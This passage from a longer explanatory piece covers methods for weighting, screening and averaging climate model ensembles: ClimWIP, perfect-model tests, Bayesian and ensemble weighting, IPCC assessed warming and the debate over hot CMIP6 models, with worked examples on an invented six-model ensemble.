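The top of the fraction is the performance weight, which is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for a model whose distance equals the width σD, and 0.02 at twice that distance. The bottom is the number of times the model is effectively present in the ensemble. If no other model resembles it, every term in the sum is close to zero and the weight barely changes. If the ensemble contains one exact copy, the distance to that copy is zero, its term is 1 and the bottom becomes 2, so each of the two gets half the weight. Finally, the researchers rescale all the weights to add up to 1.

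The two widths determine how much the distances matter. σS sets how similar two models must be to count as related. If σS is very small, the formula treats every model as independent, and if σS is very large, the formula treats them all as copies. In either case, all models get equal independence weights. Brunner and colleagues set σS to 0.54 using the distances between repeated runs of the same model, which are true duplicates. Sanderson and colleagues instead adjusted the width until models known to be unique kept a weight near 1, while each of *n* known variants received about 1/*n*.

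The other width, σD, matters more. A small value puts nearly all the weight on a few models, and a very large one weights them all equally. It sets how much extra weight a model gets for a better score, but never changes the order of the models.

### Weighting the six invented models

The invented ensemble has only one diagnostic, the past warming trend. Each model's performance weight is exp(−(*d*/0.05)²), where *d* is the difference between the model's trend and the observed 0.19°C per decade, and 0.05°C per decade is the width.

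| Model | Warming by 2100 (°C) | Difference *d* | Weight before rescaling | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 4.9% |
| B | 2.5 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 29.5% |
| C | 2.7 | +0.01 | 0.96 | 33.2% |
| D | 2.9 | +0.02 | 0.85 | 29.5% |
| E | 3.9 | +0.08 | 0.08 | 2.7% |
| F | 4.4 | +0.11 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

The weighted mean is 2.7°C, compared with 3.1°C with equal weights. B, C and D have 92% of the weight, and the two hottest models have 3% instead of a third. The standard deviation around the mean falls from 0.79°C to 0.29°C, so the projection looks much more certain.

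An independence weight barely changes the mean here. If E and F count as full duplicates, the formula halves their weights, but the mean falls only from 2.71°C to 2.69°C. The same correction lowered the equal-weighted mean by 0.2°C, because E and F carried a large share of the weight in that mean.

The width of 0.05 was an arbitrary choice, and other values give different results:

| Width (°C per decade) | Weighted mean (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) |
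|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.78 |

Lowering the value from 0.05 to 0.02 leaves the mean unchanged but halves the apparent uncertainty without any new evidence. Researchers therefore need a way to tell when the weights are too strong.

### How a perfect-model test sets the strength

Researchers can't check the weights against the climate of 2100, so they use a model as a stand-in for the real world. In this perfect-model test, they pick one model and treat its simulation of the past as the observed record. They weight the remaining models by how well each matches that record, then compare the weighted projection with the chosen model's simulation of the future. They repeat the test with every model in turn.

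Suppose model E is the truth, so that the past trend is 0.27°C per decade and the warming by 2100 is 3.9°C. An equal-weighted average of the other five models gives 2.9°C, which is a degree too low. Weighting with a width of 0.05 raises the average to 3.8°C, but most of that improvement comes from F, which has 64% of the weight and shares most of its code with E. Without F, the weighted average is 2.8°C and the equal-weighted one is 2.6°C, so weighting still helps, but far less. No set of weights could bring the result up to 3.9°C, because a weighted average always lies within the range of its models and none of the remaining ones goes above 2.9°C.

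Before testing the weights, Sanderson and colleagues removed the models closely related to whichever model was standing in for the real climate. The real climate has no close relatives in the ensemble, so leaving them in makes the weights look better than they are.

ClimWIP uses the test to check whether the uncertainty range is wide enough. If a range is meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, about 80% of the stand-ins should fall inside it. Brunner and colleagues chose the smallest σD that met this condition, because smaller values made the ranges too narrow. The calculation gave values from 0.35 to 0.58, depending on the scenario and period, and they used the average, 0.43, throughout.

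Knutti and colleagues did the same for sea ice with a 90% range and arrived at a σD of 0.37. When they kept only one model per institution, σD rose to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. They also show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing σD, because the correlation between projected and "true" ice kept improving as σD became smaller, well past the point where the ranges were too narrow.

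Sanderson and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the strength, using CMIP5 models and 12 measures of the climate of the United States and Canada. They expressed the width as a fraction of the distance between the best model and the observations. A width of 0.4 best matched the present climate. A width of about 0.7 best projected the future of the stand-ins, reducing the error by 9–10% compared with no performance weights. But at widths below 0.8, the stand-ins' actual future fell outside the projected range too often. They chose 0.8 to avoid false confidence in a national assessment with many readers and high stakes.

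The effect on projected global warming under a high-emissions scenario was not what one might expect:

| Width | Models that hold 90% of the weight | Warming by 2080–2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| No performance weights | – | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.7 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 5% (two models) | 4.1 |

As the weights grew stronger, the projection first fell and then rose above its starting point, because the two models that best matched North America happened to be warm ones. Very strong weights amount to picking a couple of models, which made projections worse in the perfect-model test.

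Another reason the moderate weights had little effect is that the better models in CMIP5 also tended to have the most near-copies, so the independence weights offset much of the effect of the performance weights. Sanderson and colleagues point out that the plain average already favoured good models to some extent because centres had copied them. They warn that this does not justify relying on plain averages in future, since a poor model could have many copies next time.

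A perfect-model test can't detect errors that all models share. If every model lacks the same feedback, the model standing in for the real climate lacks it too, and the weights will seem to work. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this limit but call the test necessary and say that passing it should increase confidence.

### What the weights did to CMIP6

Brunner and colleagues used 129 runs from 33 CMIP6 models. For observations, they averaged two reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a weather model. They looked at two scenarios, one with strong climate policy (SSP1-2.6) and one with very high emissions (SSP5-8.5).

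Before the weights were applied to the real climate, the procedure was tested on 27 models from the previous generation, CMIP5. Each of these models in turn stood in for the real climate, and its direct successors were left out of that test. The score covered the full range of projections, not just the average, so a range lost points for being far from the truth and for being needlessly wide. The weights improved this score by about 17% on average, but in around 15% of cases they made it worse, by up to about a quarter.

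The worst case was a Japanese model, MIROC-ESM. Weights based on its simulated past favoured models with less warming, but it then warmed more than the plain average. Something similar could happen with the real climate, and nobody would know until much later. The largest improvements are also less encouraging than they seem, because they often came from stand-ins far from the rest of the ensemble, and the researchers expect the real climate to be nearer the middle.

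With real observations, about half of the models received more than an equal share of the weight and half received less. The American model GFDL-ESM4 received the most, about four times an equal share. Three models, from Japan, Canada and Britain, each received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Every model with a TCR above 2.5°C received less than an equal share, although TCR was not one of the diagnostics.

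The table shows the warming for 2081–2100 relative to 1995–2014, when the planet was already almost a degree warmer than in pre-industrial times. The likely range should contain the true warming with a probability of 66%.

| Quantity | Equal weights (°C) | Weighted (°C) | Weighted likely range (°C) | Change in width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, SSP1-2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 | −24% |
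| Warming, SSP5-8.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1–4.6 | −13% |
| TCR | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6–2.2 | −38% |

Weighting narrowed the range of projected warming mostly by lowering its upper end, because the models with the most warming lost nearly all their influence. The lower end hardly moved. In the high-emissions scenario, the 90% range shrank by 30%, and warming of more than 5°C became very unlikely. For the middle of the century, the weights lowered the average projected warming by 0.1°C to 0.2°C.

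For most models, the independence weights made less difference than the performance weights, changing the model's share by less than half. But they more than doubled the share of MIROC6, which is closely related to few other models. To check the independence weights, Brunner and colleagues added a run of MIROC6 to the ensemble as if it were a new model. The weight of the original fell by almost half, as it should, and no other model was affected. When they did the same with a German model, its weight fell by only about 20%, because the formula already treated it as one of a group of related models. Several other models also lost weight, and all but one of them share components with the German model. The exception was a Japanese model with no obvious connection to it.

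The lower projection depends on the choice of diagnostics, above all the trend. Palmer and colleagues (2023) judged CMIP6 models by how well they represent the processes that shape Europe's climate. This screening removed more of the models with less warming, which raised the lower end of the range. The success of any such scheme also depends on whether models that fit the past well tend to project the future well, which perfect-model tests can check only among the models themselves.

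### Scoring the average instead of each model

ClimWIP scores each model separately and then calculates the average. Another family of methods starts from the average and looks for the weights that bring it closest to the observations. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) calls the first approach individual performance weighting and the second ensemble performance weighting.

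The invented ensemble shows the difference. Models A and E both have poor trends, 0.12 and 0.27°C per decade, and ClimWIP's formula gives them together less than 8% of the weight. But an average with 53% of A and 47% of E has a trend of 0.19°C per decade, the observed value. Ensemble weighting gives this average a perfect score because the two errors cancel. The same is true of an average with one third of B and two thirds of C. The first combination projects 3.0°C of warming by 2100 and the second 2.6°C, so the observations can't be used to choose between them.

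Choosing just one of the many combinations that fit would be arbitrary. Researchers instead use a computer to draw thousands of sets of weights, and sets that fit the observations better are drawn more often. Each set gives a projection, and together the projections form a range that includes the uncertainty about the weights. Individual weighting produces a single set, so it can't account for this uncertainty in the same way.

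In Bayesian terms, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to its likelihood times its prior probability. The likelihood measures how well the weighted average fits the observations, and the prior is how plausible the weights were before anyone looked at the observations.

### Bayesian model averaging

Climate scientists often call ensemble weighting "Bayesian model averaging". Grusdt and colleagues point out that the name means something else in statistics, where it began. The original method calculates the probability that each candidate model is the true one, given the data, and uses these probabilities as weights:

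probability of a model ∝ probability of the data if the model is true × prior probability of the model

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". This formula is a form of individual weighting, and ClimWIP's formula has the same structure. Sanderson and colleagues say the first factor can be read as the performance weight and the second as the independence weight.

The calculation makes sense if one of the candidates is true, because evidence then accumulates in its favour until it has nearly all the weight. But one model can also gain nearly all the weight when every candidate is false. Suppose two models are both wrong, and each new observation is 10% more probable under the first than under the second. After 100 independent observations, the first is about 14,000 times more probable and receives 99.99% of the weight. A weight that high suggests near-certainty that the first model is true,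 but the data show only that it fits slightly better than the second.

Statisticians call a problem "M-open" if the true process is not among the candidate models. In *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, Le and Clarke (2017) use the term for cases in which nobody can even conceive of a true model. Climate projection is M-open, since every climate model simplifies clouds and much else. In *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) describe Bayesian model averaging as flawed in this setting.

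One recommended method is stacking, in which researchers hide part of the data, find the combination of models that best predicts the hidden part, and use the weights from that combination. They don't have to decide which model is true. Stacking suits problems where the hidden data are of the same kind as the future data. For warming in 2100, researchers could only hide past observations, so they would still have to assume that the best combination for the past is also best for the future.

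ClimWIP has a more practical way to keep the weight from concentrating on a single model. It uses a perfect-model test to set σD at a value that keeps the ranges wide enough, so the evidence does not accumulate with every point on the map. Grusdt and colleagues note that researchers couldn't estimate σD from the observations along with the weights, because the estimate would grow until every model seemed compatible with the data and the weights were nearly equal.

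### Copies and priors

Grusdt and colleagues compared how the two approaches handle duplicates. For each of three pairs of models, they added up to ten copies of the second model. In the first pair, each model was perfect in one hemisphere and had random errors in the other. In the second, both had random errors everywhere. The third was two real CMIP6 models, one German and one American, whose temperature maps fit the observations about equally well.

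Since copies contain no new information, the first model should keep its share of about one half. With individual performance weights, its share fell in inverse proportion to the size of the ensemble, to about one eleventh with ten copies of its rival. With ensemble weights, its share stayed the same however many copies there were. The copies are interchangeable in the average, so only their total weight matters. If one of them has a large weight in a particular set, the others have small ones.

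Grusdt and colleagues argue that this makes separate independence weights unnecessary. However, they applied only performance weights and left out ClimWIP's independence weights, which are designed to correct this problem, so the test is not a criticism of ClimWIP as a whole.

Neither approach accounts for why two models are alike, so both reduce the weights of models that agree even though they were developed independently. Grusdt acknowledged this in a reply to a referee in July 2026, but argued that the opposite mistake is worse, because failing to reduce the weights of real copies makes the uncertainty range too narrow.

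Ensemble weighting can also make the range too narrow through the choice of prior. In a large ensemble, this can happen with the seemingly natural prior that all sets of weights are equally plausible. Nearly all possible sets spread the weight widely, so their averages are close to the plain mean. The standard deviation of these averages is that of the *N* models divided by the square root of *N* + 1. For 38 models, this leaves only 16% of the original spread before any observations are used.

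Grusdt and colleagues demonstrated this with 38 CMIP6 models. They looked for weighted averages that agreed with an estimate of the real planet's ECS instead of with past temperatures. Sherwood and colleagues had derived that estimate from several kinds of evidence in 2020. Under the prior that treats all sets alike, the range of projected warming was extremely narrow, but it was almost the same without the ECS evidence, so the prior had produced nearly all of the apparent certainty.

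They recommend a different prior, which makes very uneven weights more plausible and so allows averages far from the plain mean. With this prior, the ECS evidence did move the ensemble's average sensitivity down towards 3°C and lower the projected warming. Even so, the prior alone made the 90% range about a quarter narrower than that of the unweighted models.

Some narrowing is unavoidable, because averages always vary less than the models that go into them. The range describes where the best average might lie, but the real climate need not be an average of models. If it is more like another draw from the ensemble, it could easily fall outside that range. Grusdt and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the projection from the prior alone alongside the final one, so that readers can see how much of the certainty comes from evidence.

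## Leaving models out

Screening removes models entirely, whereas ClimWIP only shrinks their share of the average, sometimes almost to nothing. A model that fails a stated test gets a weight of zero, and the models that pass usually count equally. According to Katzenberger and colleagues, the IPCC's 2001 report had already discarded two models because their very high climate sensitivity led to extreme warming.

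A later screen may have rejected some models only because their natural fluctuations differed from the real ones. For its 2013 report, the IPCC selected five models by comparing their past Arctic sea ice with observations. From these five, it concluded that with very high emissions, the Arctic Ocean would become practically ice-free in September at some point between 2040 and 2060. In its 2021 report, the IPCC called that selection questionable. Natural fluctuations can often explain why a model's ice trend differs from the observed one.

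Since 2021, the debate about screening has mostly concerned hot models, whose climate sensitivity lies above the range supported by other evidence.

### Why CMIP6 has more hot models

In CMIP6, 18% of the models have an ECS above 5°C, and 27% have a higher ECS than any model in CMIP5, according to Carbon Brief's guest article *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). The main cause of these high values is how the models represent clouds, according to the US Geological Survey's guidance, *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* (2024). *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), a paper from New Zealand's Deep South Challenge research programme, also mentions the treatment of aerosols, the fine airborne particles that mostly cool the climate.

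The new models projected more warming than the old ones. For a low-emissions and a medium-emissions scenario, the IPCC found that the range had moved up by about 0.3°C. For very high emissions, the lower end hardly changed, but the upper end rose by about 20%. The IPCC attributed about half of the extra warming to the larger number of sensitive models. The other half arose because the new scenarios trapped more energy than the old ones they were meant to match. Leaving out the hot models should therefore undo only part of the increase.

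While the models' range of sensitivities grew, other evidence narrowed the estimated range. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues combined observed warming, evidence from ancient climates and studies of physical processes to estimate a likely ECS range of 2.6°C to 4.1°C. Other researchers found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly. The ones they tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly.

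The IPCC's 2013 report took the middle 90% of the models' results but treated it only as a likely (66%) range, to allow for sources of error that the models don't cover. This worked reasonably well because the climate sensitivities of the CMIP5 models roughly matched the other evidence. Those of the CMIP6 models did not, so the IPCC could no longer use the models this way.

### How the IPCC calculated assessed warming

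For global temperature, the IPCC replaced the plain average with what it called assessed warming. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Constrain the models with observed temperatures.** The IPCC used the methods of three studies. Liang and colleagues weighted the models by performance and independence, much as ClimWIP does. Tokarska and colleagues used the relationship between the models' warming since about 1970 and their future warming. Ribes and colleagues combined the models statistically with the whole temperature record since 1850.
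2. **Average the three results.** For each 20-year period, the IPCC took a low, a central and a high estimate from each study (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). It averaged the three low estimates, the three central ones and the three high ones.
3. **Make a separate estimate with an emulator.** This is a very simple climate model that calculates only the global average temperature. The IPCC set it to match its own estimates of ECS and TCR.
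4. **Average the two.** The constrained models and the emulator each contribute half of the final result.

A short calculation shows how ECS and TCR determine the emulator's settings. The extra energy that carbon dioxide traps, *F*, either escapes to space or goes into the ocean. In the simplest version, both flows grow in proportion to the warming, *T*:

*F* = (λ + κ) × *T*

Here λ (lambda) is the energy lost to space for each degree of warming, and κ (kappa) is the energy that the ocean takes up for each degree. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. Once the climate has settled, the ocean stops taking up heat and the warming equals the ECS, so 4 = λ × ECS. The best estimate of ECS is 3°C, which gives a λ of 1.33. At the moment of doubling, the ocean is still taking up heat and the warming equals the TCR, for which the best estimate is 1.8°C. This gives λ + κ = 4/1.8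 = 2.22, so κ is 0.89. The IPCC repeated the calculation with an ECS of 2°C and a TCR of 1.2°C for the low estimate, and with 5°C and 2.4°C for the high one.

The next table compares the plain CMIP6 average with assessed warming. Values are for 2081–2100 relative to 1850–1900, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Scenario | Plain CMIP6 average (°C) | Assessed warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
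| Medium emissions (SSP2-4.5) | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| High emissions (SSP3-7.0) | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

As with ClimWIP, the upper end of the range moves much more than the lower end. For 2100, Carbon Brief puts the difference between the averages at 0.2°C to 0.7°C, depending on the scenario, or 15% to 29% of the warming projected after 2015–2020. These differences are larger than those in the table partly because the gap widens over the century and the table averages the century's last 20 years.

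The IPCC had high confidence in its result because the different approaches gave similar answers. But the approaches rely on some of the same evidence. The observed warming of the past century constrains the models, and it is also one of the main sources for the estimates of ECS and TCR behind the emulator. An error in how scientists interpret that warming would affect both the constrained models and the emulator.

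The method doesn't exclude any model, but the hot ones have little influence on the result. The IPCC stressed that warming as fast as theirs is very unlikely but "cannot be excluded". In an interview for Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, Hausfather said that the IPCC had "sort of killed model democracy", meaning the principle of one model, one vote.

### The proposal to screen by sensitivity

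Assessed warming covers only the global average temperature. The IPCC published its data and instructions so that others could reproduce the calculation, but these are little help to someone who needs projections of daily rainfall in one river basin. For most other quantities, the IPCC relied on the CMIP6 models and expert judgement because it had no robust evidence to constrain the projections.

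Many researchers who study the impacts of climate change therefore kept averaging all the models. Hausfather and colleagues warned about this in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*. A study based on the plain CMIP6 average will show more extreme heat and more sea ice loss than the IPCC's own temperature projections imply. Comparing it with an older CMIP5 study could also mislead, because the impacts may seem to have worsened when only the mix of models has changed.

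One simple method proposed for researchers is to keep only the models whose transient climate response (TCR) lies between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range, and average them equally. The result closely matches the IPCC's assessed global warming and, unlike the IPCC's method, also provides regional maps, rainfall and daily data. The screen works because the temperature records that the IPCC used as constraints are closely related to TCR. Screening for an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) between 2.5°C and 4°C gives similar results, but it removes about 60% of the CMIP6 models, while the TCR screen removes about 40%.

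Both screens also remove models with too little warming. The screens make the average cooler only because CMIP6 has more models above the range than below it.

Hausfather and colleagues recommend using the screened set for likely outcomes and keeping the hot models for outcomes that are improbable but would do great harm. An authority designing a dam, for example, might use the screened models to estimate a river's normal flow and a hot model to check that the dam would survive a much warmer climate. Where the date doesn't matter, researchers can also keep every model and compare them at the same global warming level.

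They acknowledge that screening out a hot model also discards the other information it could provide. Drought projections for the American Southwest, for instance, are highly uncertain, but the differences between models have little to do with their climate sensitivity. Even so, they consider a screened set better than the full CMIP6 ensemble in most cases.

### Do regional impacts follow climate sensitivity?

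Within months, other climate scientists opposed the proposal in a letter to *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022). The most detailed evidence against it came two years later in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether sensitive models project worse impacts.

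They used 18 CMIP6 models with ECS values from 1.9°C to 5.6°C and compared the end of this century, under high emissions, with 1995–2014. They looked at three conditions that cause damage:

- **Floods:** the total rain in the 20 heaviest five-day spells of a 20-year period, in four monsoon regions.
- **Drought:** the number of extreme droughts a year, based on rainfall and evaporation, in three regions.
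- **Fire:** the number of days when heat, dryness and wind create a high risk of wildfire, in three regions.

Many models had several runs that differed only because of internal variability. The researchers therefore picked one run from each model, tested whether the projected change was related to ECS, and repeated this for every combination of runs. The table shows how often the relationship was statistically significant. If there were no relationship, chance alone would produce a significant result about 5% of the time.

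| Condition | Region | Combinations with a significant link to ECS |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy monsoon rain | India | 78% |
| Heavy monsoon rain | West Africa | 4% |
| Heavy monsoon rain | Central America (two regions) | 0.2% and 0% |
| Extreme drought | East Asia, central North America, Mediterranean | about 4% each |
| High fire risk | Amazon | 100% |
| High fire risk | Australia | 33% |
| High fire risk | Western North America | 0% |

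The clear exceptions are fire risk in the Amazon and heavy rain in India. In the Amazon, models with an ECS above 4.5°C typically added about 24 more high-risk days a year than the others, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about seven. But the link between ECS and fire risk there depended heavily on the models with the lowest and highest sensitivity. In western North America, the most sensitive model projected the smallest increase in fire risk, so leaving it out would raise the projected risk. Models with an ECS of around 3°C projected the largest increase.

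Swaminathan and colleagues attribute these results to the many other influences on regional climate. Aerosols can cool the land and weaken the monsoon, for example, but ECS measures only the response to carbon dioxide. Drought depends partly on where high-pressure systems settle and for how long. Global warming shifts these patterns differently in different models, and ECS does not measure these shifts.

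A model's sensitivity is also a poor guide to how well it simulates a regional climate. Swaminathan and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the five models that best reproduced today's monsoons had ECS values of 2.49°C, 2.6°C, 4.68°C, 5.16°C and 5.36°C. Four of these five would fail the ECS screen. The Norwegian model at 2.49°C and the American model at 5.16°C share most of their atmosphere and land code. Their sensitivities differ because the Southern Ocean takes up heat differently in the two models, a difference that seems to matter little for the monsoon.

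If climate sensitivity is unrelated to an impact, screening models by sensitivity is like weighting them at random. It hardly changes the average of a large ensemble, but it can easily remove the most extreme results. This matters most for small ensembles. Many impact studies use the same five CMIP6 models, chosen by an international project that compares impact models. If these studies dropped the hottest of the five, they would underestimate the risk of heavy rain in India, because the other four miss the upper half of the range projected by models with low or medium sensitivity.

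The evidence has limits. With 18 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.47 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. The researchers also sorted the models by ECS, whereas Hausfather and colleagues preferred TCR. They deliberately chose impacts that depend on more than temperature, and did not include heatwaves, for which a model's overall warming should matter much more.

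McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024), in *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, asked a related question and answered: "It depends." They weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature, then checked whether the weights improved projections of other quantities:

- **Regional temperature:** the errors shrank across most of the world, although some regions saw no significant improvement.
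- **Global rainfall:** the projection improved, but the range could be too narrow.
- **Regional rainfall:** the errors shrank in some places and not in others.

The two studies are compatible with much of the original proposal, since Hausfather and colleagues had already accepted that many impacts don't follow a model's climate sensitivity. The remaining disagreement is over the default. Hausfather and colleagues would screen models unless there is a reason not to, while Swaminathan and colleagues would keep every model unless the impact being studied is demonstrably linked to sensitivity. This link is easy to check before a study begins, and the results for drought and regional rainfall suggest researchers should check it. For regional temperature, the evidence favours discounting the hot models.

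### What a screen leaves unexplained

Another objection is that a screen corrects the average without showing what is wrong with the models. *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, a blog post on climate modelling, accepts the TCR screen as a practical "band aid" but considers it a worrying long-term solution. A model's physics is supposed to determine how much warming it projects. If researchers keep only models whose warming falls within a range set by other evidence, that evidence determines the global result and the models only add regional detail.

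The close match between the screened average and assessed warming does not confirm either of them, because the screen uses the IPCC's range for transient climate response and the IPCC's projections rest largely on the same evidence.

The post also warns that if a single number decides which models count, modelling centres may adjust their models until they produce an acceptable number. Climate models have many uncertain values, so a team can often offset an error in one formula with an opposite error in another. A model with poor cloud formulas could therefore match recent warming more closely than one with better formulas but less successful tuning. The offsetting errors might no longer cancel in a warmer climate, so the first model could be the less reliable guide to 2100.

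The post suggests setting minimum standards on several measures instead of one. A model would have to meet them all but would gain nothing from a near-perfect match on any one measure, so centres would have less reason to tune their models to it. This would also allow for models that simulate some regional features well despite running hot.

Hausfather and colleagues could reply that they never claimed to explain why some models warm too much. Planners need projections now, and finding the fault in a cloud formula may take years. They can discount such a model's global temperature without knowing the cause. But without an explanation, nobody can tell whether the same fault also affects the model's rainfall or winds, and so whether to discard those results too.

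### A sharp limit or graded weights

Any screen will keep one model and exclude another that is nearly identical if they fall on opposite sides of its limit. The Norwegian model with an ECS of 2.49°C, for example, falls 0.01°C below the ECS screen's lower limit.

In the invented ensemble, a difference of 0.1°C in one model's TCR can change the average projection by about 0.2°C. Suppose that models A to D have TCRs of 1.5°C, 1.6°C, 1.7°C and 1.9°C, and that F fails the screen because its TCR of 2.6°C is above the upper limit of 2.2°C. If model E has a TCR of 2.15°C, it passes, and the average of A to E is 2.8°C of warming by 2100. If its TCR is 2.25°C, it fails, and the average of A to D is 2.6°C.

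A graded weight declines smoothly instead. One possible formula is:

weight = exp(−(TCR − 1.8)²/(2 × 0.4²))

A model whose TCR equals the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8°C gets a weight of 1, and a model at either limit of the screen gets 0.61. E's weight is 0.68 if its TCR is 2.15°C and 0.53 if it is 2.25°C. The next table compares the two rules.

| Rule | Warming if E's TCR is 2.15°C | Warming if E's TCR is 2.25°C |
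|---|---|---|
| Keep models from 1.4°C to 2.2°C | 2.84°C | 2.58°C |
| Graded weights | 2.86°C | 2.82°C |

Changing E's TCR by 0.1°C shifts the screened result by about 0.25°C but the graded result by only 0.04°C. The smaller shift is more reasonable because the evidence on TCR is far too uncertain to distinguish 2.15°C from 2.25°C. Graded weights also keep F in the ensemble with about 3% of the total weight, so the ensemble still includes its 4.4°C of warming as an unlikely possibility.

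Moving the limit doesn't solve the problem. If the limit came from the IPCC's very likely range for TCR, 1.2°C to 2.4°C, E would pass in both cases, but a model at 2.45°C would be excluded and one at 2.35°C would not. The width of 0.4 in the graded formula is also arbitrary.

Screens are popular mainly because they are practical. An ecologist may have to run a slow computer model of a forest once for each climate model. A screen reduces the number of runs, whereas graded weights require all of them. USGS also points out that researchers should apply weights only at the end, to the forest results and not to the climate data used to produce them. The weighted average can then hide what happened in individual runs, and some results, such as maps, are difficult to weight.

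Screening can also leave too few models. Katzenberger and colleagues suggest at least five as a starting point, since averaging about five models gives most of the benefit of averaging. CMIP6 could lose 60% of its models and still have well over five. But often only some of the models have the regional data a study needs, and the ECS screen may then leave too few.

### Screening in national and regional projections

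Government bodies that prepare climate information have handled hot or outlying models in different ways. Katzenberger and colleagues report that Switzerland's CH2018 scenarios, which predate the debate about CMIP6, left out some outlying global models to narrow the ranges for temperature and rainfall. A narrower range is useful to planners, but that usefulness is not evidence that the excluded models are wrong. Katzenberger and colleagues consider exclusion most justified when a model is known to be deeply flawed, and they warn that removing rare but plausible outcomes can leave planners unprepared.

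USGS does not recommend a single method to the scientists who advise American land and wildlife managers. Its guidance illustrates the choice with an imaginary bird of prey that winters in the south-central United States and summers on the shores of Lake Superior. Extreme heat threatens the bird, which also needs plenty of sunshine and rainfall within a narrow range. ECS is closely related to temperature in both places but not to rainfall or cloud cover. Screening models by ECS would therefore make the heat projections more plausible, but it would also remove models that may have useful information about rainfall and cloud cover.

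USGS suggests first running the bird's population model with all the climate models, if time and computing power allow. If the hot models make little difference, keeping them carries little risk. If they make a large difference, the managers have to decide how much risk to accept for a species that could die out. A cautious manager might keep all the models or screen them using the wider "very likely" range of sensitivities.

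The Government of British Columbia has a standard set of eight CMIP6 models for the province. The set leaves out the British model UKESM1 (ECS 5.4°C) and Canada's own CanESM5 (ECS 5.6°C). The government describes both as advanced models from respected centres and acknowledges that excluding them discards valuable information. It suggests that a single study could use the eight models to study when a change will happen, and a larger set that includes the hot models to study the effects of a given amount of warming.

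## Reporting a range instead of one projection

Averaging, weighting and screening differ in how much influence they give each model, but all three merge the results into one projection. Some physicists, philosophers and economists object to merging and would rather publish the range of results, or keep each model's result separate until somebody has to make a decision.

### Why a share of the models is not a probability

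In the invented ensemble, models B, C and D project between 2.5°C and 2.9°C of warming by 2100. Since they are three of the six, it is tempting to conclude that warming has a 50% chance of ending up in that interval. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, argue that such probabilities are misleading for nearly every climate quantity, even if researchers weight the models first. Their argument rests on four premises:

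1. Forecasters can trust a probability only after checking it against many outcomes. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain, their method works.
2. Climate scientists can't do this check for projections decades ahead.
3. Past observations can't fill the gap. Modellers have already used them to develop the models, and the future climate will be unlike any that scientists have observed, so a method that was reliable for the twentieth century could still fail in the twenty-first.
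4. No existing model is a candidate for the truth, since every one gets some relevant processes wrong.

Stainforth and colleagues conclude that observations can reveal a model's faults but can't turn an ensemble's projections into probabilities for the real world. They add that two published methods for calculating such probabilities gave very different results, even at the global scale.

Stainforth also says in a set of slides that a cluster of similar results does not make that outcome more probable, because the models depend on each other. Suppose the centre behind model C submits two more variants that project the same warming. Five of the eight models then lie between 2.5°C and 2.9°C, and the apparent probability rises from 50% to 63%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

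Several philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Wendy Parker sees little reason, in most cases, to treat model results as credible quantitative estimates of future change. Gregor Betz argues that scientists should report which outcomes are possible instead of how probable they are. Roman Frigg and colleagues used a simple equation for a fish population to show that a small mistake in a model's equations can make its probabilities badly wrong, though this doesn't establish whether the average climate is as sensitive to such mistakes.

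Everyone agrees that climate scientists lack a long record of checked forecasts, but there is disagreement about whether anything can replace it. Perfect-model tests are meant as a substitute, but they can only show that a method works among the models. Some of the model faults that Stainforth and colleagues listed in 2007 have become less common. For example, many models now include the carbon cycle. But their grids are still too coarse to resolve clouds.

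Stainforth and colleagues make a partial exception for average global temperature. Much simpler models, which track only the energy the planet gains and loses, support the complex models' results, although both may rely on the same assumptions about the ocean. This helps explain why the IPCC could attach probabilities to its assessed warming but not to most regional changes.

### What the range means

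Stainforth instead proposes reporting the full range of plausible model results, which he calls a "non-discountable envelope". For the invented ensemble, this would be 2.2°C to 4.4°C. The term means that nobody has good grounds to ignore any outcome in this range, though the true value could lie outside it. Stainforth also describes the envelope as a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty, meaning that the real uncertainty is at least this wide. A new model could widen the range but never narrow it.

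The range can matter more to a planner than the average, even with a single model. Stainforth and colleagues ran one model 49 times, changing only the starting conditions. Average winter rainfall around the Mediterranean over eight years varied by about 17% between runs. The average of the runs is of little use to a planner if a critical threshold lies within that range, such as the rainfall below which a reservoir runs dry.

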